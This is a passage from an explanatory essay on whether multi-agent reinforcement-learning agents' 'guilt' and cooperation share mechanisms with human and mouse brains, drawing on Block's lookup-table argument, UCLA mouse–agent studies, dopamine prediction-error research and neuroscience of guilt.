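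A designer could in principle build an agent that plays Cleanup from a table listing every possible sequence of observations and the action a person who felt guilt would take after each. If the table also covered the orchard, the agent would pass the orchard test. On a purely behavioural account, the agent would feel guilt, even though it would only be looking up its next move.

One objection is that no such machine could exist. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In Cleanup, even if an agent could distinguish only two observations at each of 1,000 steps, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences. Block answers that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, whether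 or not anyone could build it.

Dennett, who responded to an early version of the paper, suggested a repair under which sensible behaviour counts as intelligent only if the system produces it without a search that grows exponentially. Block welcomed this as a concession, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition might exclude people, whose minds may only postpone that exponential growth for long enough to get by.

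The size of the table matters more if behaviour is evidence of a mind and not the definition of one. A real network has far fewer weights than the table has entries. If it acted as a guilty person would across a huge range of unfamiliar situations, it could not have stored a response to each one. It would have to be using some regularity, though that regularity might not be guilt. An agent that has seen only one small game gives much weaker evidence of anything beyond memorised moves, because a short list of habits could account for all its behaviour.

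Block describes his machine as an extension of an older argument against behavioural accounts, in which a perfect actor shows every sign of pain without feeling any. A con artist can fake guilt in the same way, by apologising, looking wretched and even repaying the money. Dennett's followers can reply that the con artist would eventually give himself away, because he would behave differently if nobody were watching. That reply does not work for Block's machine, because its table also lists what a guilty person would do when nobody is watching.

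None of this requires an agent to work like a human brain. Block also imagines Martians who match people in conversation, trade and scholarship but process information very differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out a certain kind of mechanism, such as looking up stored answers, but allows many others.

### Eyes, wings and social motives

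People and learning agents have no common ancestry, but convergence is a reason to expect them to have similar mechanisms. Convergence happens when separate lineages, or separate training runs, independently arrive at the same solution. Human ancestors had to cooperate in groups where individuals could gain by being selfish, and so do agents in Cleanup. Evolution and training both tend to preserve what works. If similar problems under similar pressures usually lead to the same mechanism, agents that cooperate probably do so in much the way people do.

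Putnam raised a version of this argument against himself. He noted that octopuses and mammals had evolved "virtually identical" eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have given every creature in pain the same physical state, though he thought that was a lot to hope for.

Even the eyes are less alike than he suggested. Both have a lens that casts an image onto a light-sensitive surface. But Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that they have different pigments and retinas and focus in different ways, so they respond to different light and at different speeds. Insects have compound eyes, which build up a picture from many small units that face in different directions. In 2012 Polger and Shapiro denied that camera eyes and compound eyes were a real case of one function with two mechanisms, but they later revised their standard and accepted the example in their 2016 book. Evolution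 has therefore met the need to see with at least two quite different designs.

Wings are a similarly mixed case. A bird's wing is an arm with feathers, a bat's is skin stretched between long fingers, and an insect's has no bones. All three push air downwards, because an animal heavier than air cannot stay up otherwise. Birds and bats also share a pattern of arm bones, but they inherited it from a common ancestor that could not fly, so that similarity isn't due to convergence.

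In these examples, the shared features are mostly those that the task demands, while the rest depends on the starting materials and on chance. For the argument to work for social motives, several things would have to be true:

- **The problems would have to be similar.** People choose partners, remember slights for years and hear about one another from third parties. Agents in Cleanup are with the same four others for 1,000 steps.
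- **So would the limits on solving them.** People have to guess how others are doing from incomplete signs. The 2018 agents observe everyone's running reward, so they have no need for anything like reading a face.
- **There would have to be few workable solutions.** Cleanup has several, since agents have learned to cooperate there with very different reward terms, and the simulated evolution of rewards probably did not arrive at guilt.
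- **The agents would have to reach the solution independently.** The "guilt" penalty came from a model of human choices, so its likeness to people is copied. Only what a network develops for itself could count as convergence.

Human guilt and the 2018 penalty can both give an early warning, perhaps because the task requires one, as flight requires pushing air down. But that tells us little about how guilt or the penalty works, just as knowing that a wing must push air down tells us little about how the wing does it.

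Convergence on guilt at the middle grain would be more plausible in a game that agents could hardly win without it. Partners might remember which agent had let them down and refuse to play with it again until it made amends to the particular partner it had wronged. A single network might, by chance, develop an internal state that began when it wronged a partner and ended when it made amends. If many separately trained networks of different designs all developed such a state, that would be good evidence for convergence.

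## Have brains and artificial agents been shown to share a social mechanism?

In two studies, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) recorded brain activity in pairs of mice and trained pairs of artificial agents on similar tasks. The group then compared the brain activity with activity in the agents' networks to look for a shared social mechanism. A mechanism found in both mice and agents would be a good candidate for one that people have too.

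### Activity shared between two mice

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, put two mice that were unfamiliar with each other in a cage, each with a miniature microscope on its head. The microscopes recorded the activity of cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour. An opaque board separated the mice for ten minutes. For the next twenty, they could sniff, chase, fight or ignore each other.

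The researchers recorded excitatory cells, which make other cells more active, and inhibitory cells, which quieten them, in separate pairs of mice. They then looked for activity that the two mice in a pair had in common:

1. They gave each recorded cell in one mouse a weight and added up the weighted activity, which produced a single signal that rose and fell over time. They did the same for the other mouse.
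2. A program chose the weights that made the two signals vary together as strongly as possible. If X and Y are the two recordings, it looked for the lists of weights w and v, each of length 1, that give Xw and Yv the largest covariance.
3. The program then looked for further pairs of signals, using weights at right angles to those it had already found.
4. To rule out chance, the researchers shifted one mouse's recording in time 10,000 times. They kept a pair of signals only if it matched better than 97.5 per cent of the shifted versions.

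Suppose each mouse has one cell that is active when the two mice are close together and another that is active when that mouse grooms itself. The program would give the first cell a large weight in both mice, because the distance between the mice is the same for both. It would give the grooming cells little weight, because the mice groom at different times.

Zhang and colleagues call the patterns that pass the test the "shared neural subspace" and the remaining activity the "unique" subspace. Shared patterns accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance in inhibitory cells and about 5 per cent in excitatory cells. No shared patterns were found while the board separated the mice.

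The mice's similar brain activity does not seem to come only from moving in step. Coordinated movement made up only 9 per cent of the variation in their behaviour, and the shared patterns also contained information about the partner's independent behaviour. Most of the shared activity is still unexplained, since all the measured behaviour of both mice accounted for only 28 per cent of it in inhibitory cells.

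The more a pair of mice fought, the more of their inhibitory cells' activity they shared, so shared activity was not a sign of friendliness. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because mice have to pay close attention to each other in a fight.

### A chaser and an explorer

The agents played on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. An explorer tried to reach new tiles, while a chaser tried to block the explorer by colliding with it. Each could see the other only within a window of 7 by 7 tiles. Each learned from its own reward and had its own network of 256 recurrent units, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. The researchers trained ten pairs for 80 million steps each.

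The chasers learned to follow the explorers. The researchers applied the same method to the agents, with network units in place of brain cells, and also found shared patterns. As in the mice, the units that contributed most to shared activity were largely different from those that contributed most to unique activity. The chaser's network also contained more information about its partner than the explorer's did, and the same was true of the more aggressive mouse in a pair.

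For comparison, the researchers trained agents in a non-social version of the game, with no reward for collisions and no view of the partner. These agents explored without chasing and had significantly fewer shared patterns. They still had almost none when given the same view as the social agents or a view of the whole grid. Similar inputs alone therefore don't cause two networks to share activity.

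The contrast between 30 and 5 per cent has no equivalent in the agents, because their networks have no separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they could record only a small part of each mouse's brain but the whole of each agent's network.

### Removing the shared activity

Two brains can share activity because they respond to the same events, so finding shared activity doesn't show that it affects behaviour. Neuroscientists disagree about how to show that it does. Giacomo Novembre and Gian Domenico Iannetti argued that researchers have to stimulate both brains at once. *Beyond correlation versus causation* (2021) replies that this is a promising method but not the only valid one.

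Researchers can remove the shared activity from an artificial agent. Zhang and colleagues removed the ten strongest shared patterns from the chaser's network activity at each step, before the network chose its move. The chaser then collided with the explorer significantly less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing 25 random patterns, which accounted for about as much variance but did not overlap with the shared ones, had no significant effect.

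This shows that the chaser needs something in those ten patterns, but it may need only the explorer's location. Suppose two cars approach a junction, each with a sensor that measures the distance to the other. The readings rise and fall together, so the method above would find a shared pattern in the cars' computers. If someone removed that pattern from one computer, the car might fail to brake because it no longer had the distance measurement, whether or not the other car's computer contained the same pattern.

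The researchers found further support for this explanation when they paired trained chasers with an agent that moved at random. That agent did not use a network to choose its moves, so it had no network activity for the chaser to share. The social chasers still collided with it more often and kept it in view longer than chasers from the non-social game. Chasing therefore depends on tracking the partner, and two networks that track each other would be expected to share activity.

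### Mice that have to poke together

The group's other study, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), used a cooperative task rather than chasing. The researchers trained thirsty mice in pairs, with a transparent, perforated divider between them. Each mouse had a nose port at one end of its compartment and a water port at the other. If both mice poked their noses into their nose ports within a set time of each other, both got water. If only one poked, neither got water. Over 30 daily sessions, the researchers shortened the time allowed from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then to 0.75.

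The researchers shuffled the order of one mouse's pokes relative to its partner's to estimate how often two mice would succeed by chance. Of 38 pairs, 76 per cent did better than chance. The mice learned to go to the partner's side, to wait if they arrived first and to touch noses through the divider before poking.

| Change to the task | Result |
|---|---|
| An opaque divider hides the partner | Fewer successes and more misses; waiting and nose-touching almost disappear |
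| Each mouse gets water for its own pokes | Coordination no better than chance |
| One mouse gets water for any poke, but the other has to match it | The mouse that has to match does no better than chance |

The result with the opaque divider shows that the mice were not just poking at regular intervals. The last row is evidence against simple copying, because a mouse could have earned water by copying its partner but failed to. The mouse seems to have needed a partner that also had a reason to wait.

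The researchers recorded 12,798 cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion, pain and social decisions. Some cells responded to the partner's distance from its port. When the divider was opaque, the proportion of these cells fell by 76 per cent, while the proportion that responded to the mouse's own position fell by only 23 per cent.

The researchers also silenced the region. When they reduced its activity with a drug, the mice succeeded less often and waited less, although they poked about as often in total and were as sociable as before in a separate test. In another experiment, silencing the region for one second just before a poke reduced the success rate, while silencing it for one second afterwards had no effect on the trials that followed. This is good evidence that the region contributes to coordination. But the silencing affected every kind of cell there,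 and Jiang and colleagues say the causal role of the cells' specific responses has yet to be tested.

### "Hold" and "proceed" units

The agents' version used a grid with a barrier down the middle. Each agent had to reach its own port within two steps of the other, then collect "water". Apart from a bonus for exploring early in training, each agent's reward was

4 × (successful trials) − 0.5 × (misses) − 0.1 × (steps)

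The agents also learned to wait, standing still or moving back when the partner was further from its port. Removing the partner's position from the agents' input made them succeed less often. Agents trained without this information from the start learned to drink alone but not to coordinate.

Jiang and colleagues identified two kinds of unit in the trained networks. "Hold" units were most active when the agent was near its port and its partner was far away, and "proceed" units when both were near. Both kinds were more common in agents that had to coordinate than in agents trained to drink alone. The researchers then switched off up to 40 units of one kind at a time.

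| Units switched off | Total pokes | Successful trials | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Little change | Fewer | More |
| Proceed | 73% fewer | Fewer | No increase |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Switching off units in an agent is more informative than removing the shared patterns from the chaser, because the errors depended on which units were switched off. An agent poked too early without its hold units and often failed to poke at all without its proceed units.

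The units' names add little to this. The researchers chose hold units by how strongly their activity followed the difference between the two agents' distances, so "gap units" would describe them equally well and be less likely to suggest patience.

Neither kind of unit has a tested counterpart in the mice. The researchers could tell from a mouse's brain activity whether it was about to hold or proceed, but they did not silence only the cells involved. Results from the agents suggest that silencing cells that are active when the partner is far away should lead to more misses, and that silencing cells that are active when both mice are near should lead to fewer pokes. Silencing the whole region produced neither result, but that doesn't refute the predictions, because it would have affected both kinds of cell at once.

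### No concern for the partner needed

Nothing in either task required an agent to care about its partner. The chaser and the explorer mostly worked against each other. In the coordination task, an agent's reward did not depend on whether its partner enjoyed the result. Suppose an agent is next to its port and its partner is five steps away. If the agent pokes now, it loses 0.5 and gains nothing. Even a completely selfish agent would wait for its partner to arrive, because both can then poke and the agent gets 4.

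In Cleanup, an agent can do better by leaving the work to others, but in the coordination task, an agent that leaves the work to its partner gets nothing. Agents in the coordination task therefore don't need a social term such as "guilt" to make them do their share.

The mice may not have cared about each other's thirst either. In one test, the researchers let one mouse in a trained pair drink freely beforehand. It then poked far less, although this left its thirsty partner without water. The test gives no sign of concern for the partner, but it doesn't show indifference, because the mouse may not have understood that its partner depended on it.

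In a similar test on agents, Jiang and colleagues trained pairs in which one agent got random rewards unrelated to poking, and these pairs never learned to coordinate. They consider this consistent with the result in mice, since in both cases coordination required both partners to have something to gain.

The mouse, however, poked less once it was no longer thirsty, even though it had already learned the task. Its poking depended on a current need, which is part of what makes thirst a motive. The trained agent had a learned habit of coordinating but no equivalent of thirst, because its network received only positions on the grid. Once its weights were frozen, it would keep poking whether or not it was still rewarded.

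Shared activity is no better as a sign of concern for another agent. Zhang and colleagues also found it in three other games: one that rewarded both agents for interacting, a version of the coin-collecting game Coins, and one in which a "capturer" hunted a "gatherer". If shared activity appears between partners, between rivals, and between hunters and their prey, we can't use it to tell these relationships apart.

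The researchers' controls also indicate that the shared activity is related to social interaction. It was absent when the mice were apart, and neither similar inputs nor identical actions produced it in agents. In both mice and agents, it contained information about the partner. These results support the claim that both keep track of a partner and use that information to choose what to do. The similarity is real but limited, and it may come from the demands of the task, since an agent could hardly catch or wait for a partner in any other way.

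### From the papers to the press releases

Zhang and colleagues mostly write about similar "dynamics", meaning patterns of activity over time. UCLA Health's press release on the paper, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, quotes Weizhe Hong, who led the research with Jonathan Kao, as saying that "the neural mechanisms driving social interaction are remarkably similar" in brains and AI systems.

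Saying that brains and artificial agents share a social mechanism is a much stronger claim than saying that they behave alike. A pendulum and an electrical circuit can oscillate in the same pattern, and even obey the same equation, but one works by gravity and the other by electric charge. To show that two mechanisms are similar, researchers would also have to show that their corresponding parts have corresponding functions.

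The release also says that disrupting the agents provided direct evidence that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". The paper makes the narrower claim that the parts of the network contributing to shared activity matter for the agents' behaviour. Those parts may matter because they track the partner. The researchers did not remove shared activity from the mice, which they describe as technically challenging.

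The difference is smaller for the cooperation study because the paper's own language is strong. Its abstract calls the agents' strategies and network activity "reminiscent" of those in the brain, but the summary printed with it describes a "remarkable convergence" and suggests that the shared principles may be requirements for "any intelligent system engaged in real-time cooperation". Ten pairs of agents with one network design, on one task, are limited evidence for a claim about any intelligent system.

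UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* goes further by saying that disrupting specific units in the agents confirmed that specialised circuits drive cooperation in both biological and artificial intelligence. An experiment on artificial agents cannot confirm what drives cooperation in mice.

| What researchers disrupted | In mice | In agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared activity | Not tested | Less chasing |
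| Information about the partner | An opaque divider reduced coordination | Removing the partner's position reduced coordination |
| Cells or units linked to holding or proceeding | Not tested separately | Different errors for each kind |
| A whole brain region | Less coordination | No direct equivalent |

Only the second row compares similar interventions in mice and agents, and it concerns what they need to perceive, not how they process it.

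### How similar is a network to a brain?

The UCLA researchers compared mice with mice and agents with agents, then noted features that the two sets of results had in common. They did not match the units in an agent to the cells in a mouse. Vision researchers often compare networks with brains more directly, and they have found that even a high similarity score can be misleading.

One common method compares an animal's brain with a network by showing both the same pictures. For each pair of pictures, researchers measure how much the brain's two responses differ, then do the same for the network. This gives two tables of differences, and the researchers calculate how well the tables agree. Agreement is higher if both the brain and the network respond similarly to cats and dogs but very differently to cats and cars.

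Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that high scores of this kind are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Many features occur together in photographs, so a network that recognises animals by their fur and a person who recognises them by their shape could both separate cats from cars. Bowers and colleagues pointed out that high-scoring networks often fail to reproduce the findings of controlled psychology experiments on human vision. They wanted researchers to change one feature at a time and see whether people and networks respond alike.

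In related work, Marin Dujmović, Bowers and others showed that a network can get a misleadingly high score for similarity to a visual system while relying on a feature that the monkeys in the comparison had never seen. They added a small patch to each picture, in a position that indicated what the picture showed, so that the network could classify pictures by the patch alone. By choosing the positions carefully, they could make the network's table of differences agree well with a table from the monkeys' brains.

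Defenders of these networks replied that a poor result refutes a particular network, not the approach, and that researchers can train another network on different pictures or with a different design and test that one. The defenders also argued that common benchmarks are useful because every model must make predictions about the same data, and that controlled experiments can be added to these benchmarks.

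The most convincing reply is an experiment that Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published in 2019. They used a network to design unusual pictures that should make chosen cells in a monkey's visual cortex fire strongly. When they showed monkeys the pictures, many of the cells fired more than they did for ordinary photographs. Since the network could predict how the brain would respond to new pictures, its match with earlier data was more than a coincidence, although it may still work differently from the brain in other respects.

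The UCLA studies have a weakness similar to the one Bowers described. In the coordination task, the partner's distance from its port, the time left before it arrives and the agent's chance of reward all change together. An artificial unit and a brain cell could both respond as the partner approaches, one because of the distance and the other because water is near. Separating these explanations would require trials in which water is unavailable when the partner is close, or available when it is far away.

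### Dopamine and prediction errors

Neuroscientists have a better case for a shared mechanism in learning. It concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells release, and the reward prediction error, a quantity that many learning algorithms use. If V is the reward that a learner expects from its situation onwards, the error at each step is

δ = r + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

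where r is the reward it has just received and γ is the discount factor. The error is positive if things turn out better than expected and negative if they turn out worse. The learner uses it to correct its expectations.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. To keep the numbers simple, γ is 1.

| Situation | Error when the light comes on | Error when juice is due |
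|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | +1 | −1 |

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like this table. The cells fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment the monkey expected it.

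That drop is a much more specific match than two systems both containing information about a partner. The equation also came from research on learning algorithms, so nobody had fitted it to the dopamine cells.

Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. An animal that already knows that a sound predicts sugar normally learns little about a light added to the sound, because it already expects the sugar. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine cells when the expected sugar arrived. The rats then learned more about the added light, as would be expected if the activation acted as a prediction error.

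Research on AI later suggested a more detailed version. An ordinary learner predicts the average reward, but a distributional learner makes many predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Each prediction moves up by a × δ when the reward is higher than predicted and down by b × |δ| when it is lower. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a prediction V settles where a × (10 − V) = b × V, so V = 10a / (a + b). It settles at 5 if a equals b, at 7.5 if a is three times b, and at 2.5 if b is three times a.

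In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues looked for this variety in recordings from mice. They found that different dopamine cells switched from a drop in firing to a burst at different sizes of reward, as if some were set to a higher expected reward than others. The researchers could also use the cells' responses to estimate the range of rewards the mice had received.

### Is dopamine a prediction error after all?

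In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different account of dopamine. They suggested that an animal looks back from a reward to learn which events tend to precede it, and that dopamine signals an event whose causes are worth learning. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times with no warning. The dopamine response to each reward grew with experience, as their model predicted. A standard prediction-error model did not predict this growth, because experience should not make an unpredictable reward more surprising.

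In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the view that dopamine signals prediction errors. They trained mice to expect water after a smell, then added extra water at other times. When the extra water came without warning, the dopamine response to the smell fell. When a different smell announced the extra water, the response fell much less. If the response depended only on how often the smell had preceded rewards, it should have weakened in both cases, because the original smell preceded a smaller share of the rewards. A prediction-error model could explain the difference, provided it represented the mouse's situation correctly.

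That condition is still in dispute. A prediction error depends on what the animal takes its current situation to be, which researchers cannot observe directly. If they can choose a new description of the situation after each surprising result, the theory becomes hard to refute. Prediction error is still the standard account of these dopamine signals, but researchers seriously disagree about how much it explains.

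Even the best case for a mechanism shared by brains and learning algorithms is still contested after decades of experiments, including interventions in living brains. The UCLA comparisons are recent, and nobody has yet tested them with such experiments.

The dopamine case also concerns how a learner uses rewards, whatever they are. The agents in both UCLA studies learned from a form of prediction error, and so did the "guilty" agents in Cleanup, whose errors included the penalty for being ahead. If dopamine signals prediction errors, these agents and people share part of a learning mechanism. But with that same mechanism, one learner could learn to comfort a friend and another to take the friend's apples, depending on what each finds rewarding.

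## What evidence would establish a mechanistic likeness?

To show that an agent's "guilt" works like a person's, researchers would have to know how guilt works in people, find the corresponding parts in the trained network and test whether those parts do the same job. A reasonable standard has five requirements:

1. Researchers describe the human mechanism: its parts, what each part does and how the parts affect one another.
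2. They match those parts and operations to parts and operations in the agent.
3. Disabling a matched part impairs the same acts in both and leaves the same other acts intact.
4. The agent makes the mistakes people make, acquires the behaviour in a similar order, and does what the mechanism predicts in situations that played no part in finding the match.
5. Rival explanations fail these tests.

The human mechanism has to come first, because nobody can match a network to a mechanism that nobody has described.

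### What brain scans show about guilt

Chang, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion*, looked for guilt in a trust game. An Investor decides how much of $10 to send to a Trustee, the researchers multiply that amount by four, and the Trustee decides how much to send back. Thirty people played as Investors and stated how much they expected to get back. Seventeen of them later played 28 rounds as Trustees in a brain scanner. In each round, they saw an Investor's real offer, guessed how much that Investor expected back, and then decided how much to return.

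The researchers used Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model of guilt, which gives the Trustee the utility

U = M − θ × max(E − S, 0)

where M is the money the Trustee keeps, S is the amount sent back, E is the amount the Trustee thinks the Investor expects, and θ is the Trustee's sensitivity to guilt. Suppose the Trustee has $40 and thinks the Investor expects $20. If θ is 1.5, sending back $20 is worth 20, while keeping everything is worth 40 − 1.5 × 20 = 10. If θ is 0.5, keeping everything is worth 30. A Trustee with θ above 1 therefore does best by sending back exactly what the Investor seems to expect.

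Most Trustees sent back close to the expected amount. Several brain regions were more active when Trustees matched the expectation than when they fell short of it. These included the insula, which also responds to pain and disgust; the supplementary motor area; the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which contributes to self-control; and the temporoparietal junction, which contributes to thinking about other minds. When Trustees sent back less than expected, regions that respond to reward were more active.

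Chang and colleagues suggest that the insula signals how bad it would feel to let the Investor down. This signal would then reach the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex through the supplementary motor area and help restrain the temptation to keep the money. Their evidence is that, among 17 people, those with more activity in one region tended to have more in the next. Such correlations can suggest a chain, but they don't show which region acts on which.

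The experiment also could not separate guilt from empathy, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. A Trustee who feels the Investor's disappointment and one who feels bad about causing it would both send the money back, and the insula probably responds in both cases. The insula also responds when people reject unfair offers. *The Critical Role of the Right Dorsal and Ventral Anterior Insula* (2020) links the right anterior insula to departures from social norms in trust and fairness games, so activity there may mean only that something important has gone wrong.

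Later studies have added detail but have not settled this. Gädeke and colleagues found more activity in the left anterior insula when a partner lost money through the participant's choice than through the partner's own, but they call it a small effect in a small cluster. They also compared their scans with a "guilt signature", a pattern of brain activity that Yu and colleagues had derived from two earlier studies. The scans resembled the signature on average, but people whose scans resembled it more closely did not show a larger guilt effect in their happiness ratings.

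Researchers would also have to compare an agent with a range of people, some of whom may barely have the mechanism in question. According to *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* (2016), activity in the anterior insula followed anticipated guilt less closely in people with more of the interpersonal traits of psychopathy.

### Being ahead and being behind

The 2018 agents' "guilt" is a dislike of being ahead, which researchers have also studied in the brain. In *Distinguishing neural correlates of context-dependent advantageous- and disadvantageous-inequity aversion*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2018) asked participants to estimate numbers of dots. If the participant or a co-player answered wrongly, the co-player had a 50 per cent chance of receiving a painful stimulus. The participant then divided money between the two of them, believing the co-player would never learn of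 the choice.

When participants' own mistake had caused the pain, they minded being ahead more and being behind less than when the mistake was the co-player's. People whose response to being ahead changed a lot were no more likely than others to show a large change in their response to being behind. In brain scans, the change in the response to being ahead involved the left anterior insula and two prefrontal regions, one of which contributes to thinking about other minds. The change in the response to being behind involved the left posterior insula and its connections with regions that process emotion and conflict.

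These results add to the doubts about calling the 2018 penalty "guilt". Having caused harm changed how much weight people gave to being ahead, so guilt seems to act on their dislike of being ahead and cannot simply be that dislike. The designer sets the weight of the agents' penalty once, and nothing an agent does to anyone can change it.

Other studies found more overlap between the two kinds of inequity. *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions* (Güroğlu, Will and Crone, 2014) reports that choosing an unequal split involved the anterior insula and the same two frontal regions whoever benefited. *Overlapping and distinct representations of advantageous and disadvantageous inequality* (2014) also found regions that responded to both. Gao and colleagues object that in such designs, a person who is further ahead usually also has more money, so the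 activity may reflect the money. Their method avoids this by changing who caused the pain. But it shows where guilt alters the response to inequality, which may not be where the brain first registers inequality, so both sets of results could be right.

People may not consistently dislike having more than others. *Advantageous Inequity Aversion Does Not Always Exist* reports that they seemed to dislike it when they could decide the split, but to prefer it when they could not.

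### Caring for pups and comforting adults

Researchers have better causal evidence for a social mechanism in mice, though it concerns comforting rather than guilt. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* summarises experiments that Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and others published in *Nature* in 2026. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. Both activities involved the medial preoptic area, which was already known to be involved in parenting. When the researchers silenced the cells there that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted stressed adults less.

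Hong says in the release that "the same circuits" serve both behaviours, but Sun, summarising the work for a talk, describes "partially overlapping" groups of cells that share a pathway to the brain's dopamine system. The release also concludes that helping is rewarding in itself, because comforting releases dopamine in a region that processes reward. This conclusion is plausible but depends on what dopamine signals, which neuroscientists still dispute.

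This circuit would be a better template for concern than for guilt, because a mouse can groom a frightened companion without having frightened it, and none of the experiments involved wrongdoing. The experiments also don't show that people comfort one another through the same cells.

Current accounts of human guilt, then, include candidate brain regions, formulas that describe what people do, and a proposed order of events. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), following the philosophers of science Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver, calls an account of what a system does a "mechanism sketch" if it leaves out some of the structural details. The paper applies the term to accounts of artificial networks, but the term fits these accounts of guilt just as well.

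### Matching parts as well as results

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism behind it. Otherwise, the model only redescribes the phenomenon. Their rule, as quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), requires the model's variables to correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations between components.

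Establishing a mechanistic likeness takes more than prediction. One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of people moving both index fingers from side to side. If the fingers start by moving in parallel and speed up, they suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. The model predicts the switch with a short equation, but none of its terms stands for a nerve or a muscle, so the equation can't be used to work out what would happen after damage to a particular nerve.

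A model of guilt could predict every payment a Trustee makes without showing how the brain chooses the amount. The brain might first estimate what the Investor expects and then compare the payment with that estimate, or it might follow a rule such as "send back half" that produces similar payments.

Matching a network to a brain is difficult because they have no parts in common. One solution is to match both to the same short description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines the condition that such a match has to meet for a network. Suppose the description has three steps:

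- L is how much a neighbour has lost.
- C is 1 if the agent caused the loss and 0 if it did not.
- G is L × C, the loss the agent is responsible for.

Researchers choose a way of translating the network's activity into values of L, C and G. They can then run the network and translate its later layers' activity into G, or translate the earlier activity into L and C and multiply them. The match is consistent if both methods give the same answer. For a loss of 2, both should give 2 if the agent caused it and 0 if another player did.

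If researchers could do the same for a brain, with the same L, C and G, the brain and the network would share at least this much organisation. However, with a sufficiently complicated translation, researchers could find almost any pattern in almost any activity. They should therefore keep the translation simple, choose it using one set of scenes and test it on another. They should not require the network to match a person's brain more closely than another person's brain does.

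A 2025 preprint on mice, *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*, comes closer to this kind of match than comparisons of choices do. Pairs of mice foraged together and settled into leader and follower roles. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the value functions that guided each mouse's decisions from its behaviour, then decoded these values from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. Disrupting that region impaired cooperation, particularly in followers, and changed how the mice weighed information about themselves and their partners.

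This connects an inferred motive to activity inside an animal, but the cells also carried information about the partner's position. If a value depends mainly on where the partner is, researchers might decode it from cells that represent only the position. Disrupting the whole region doesn't separate the two kinds of information, because it affects both. The match is also between a mouse and a model of that mouse's behaviour, so it doesn't show that a separately trained network works in the same way.

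### Disabling the matched part

Chang and colleagues made a prediction that would test their account of guilt, and which researchers could adapt for an agent.

| Region disrupted | Money sent back | Experience of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Less | Remains |
| Insula, or the cingulate and supplementary motor areas | Less | Weaker |

The second column alone would not distinguish the regions, since disrupting any of them should make people less generous. The third column distinguishes a region that produces the feeling from one that helps people act on it. Chang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that disruption reduces repayment, but they present the difference between the regions as a prediction.

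An agent can't report a feeling, so researchers would have to use the matched internal signal instead of a report. If they removed the signal, the agent should stop making amends. If they blocked only the signal's effect on the choice of action, the agent should also stop making amends, but the signal should still be present. Neither kind of damage should affect unrelated skills, just as a person with a damaged insula can still count money.

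Jiang and colleagues found that switching off different units in their coordinating agents produced different errors, so this kind of test is practical. But it can mislead. Removing a signal may put a network into a state it has never been in, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing the signal with a value recorded in another scene. Conversely, if a network has a second copy of the signal, removing one copy would change nothing.

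### Errors, development and new situations

Two systems that solve a problem well may have little in common except the right answer, so shared mistakes are often better evidence. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* describes a useful candidate. Participants estimated numbers of dots alongside three other people, and believed that wrong answers led to someone receiving an electric shock. They then chose how much compensation to pay. Of the eight models that the researchers compared, the one that fitted best was

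D = κ × H / W + η

where D is the payment a participant considers right, H is the severity of the shock, W is the number of people who answered wrongly, κ is the participant's sensitivity and η is a fixed amount. If the shock has severity 4 and the participant alone was wrong, D is 4κ + η. If all four people were wrong, it is κ + η, although the victim suffers just as much. An agent whose amends shrank in the same way, without training on human choices, would share something more particular than helpfulness. The designer would have to make sure that the reward did not already favour dividing the blame.

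Gao and colleagues' results provide another pattern to look for. After harming someone, an agent should mind being ahead more and being behind less.

The order in which behaviours develop is weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues report that children object early to getting less than others, but object to getting more only from about the age of eight, when they have more self-control and a better understanding of other minds. Researchers could save copies of an agent throughout training and check whether it develops these responses in the same order. But in the 2018 study, "envy" had a much larger weight than "guilt", and that alone might lead an agent trained with both penalties to learn to respond to being behind before it learns to respond to being ahead. A different order would not refute the likeness either, since two people can acquire the same skill in different ways.

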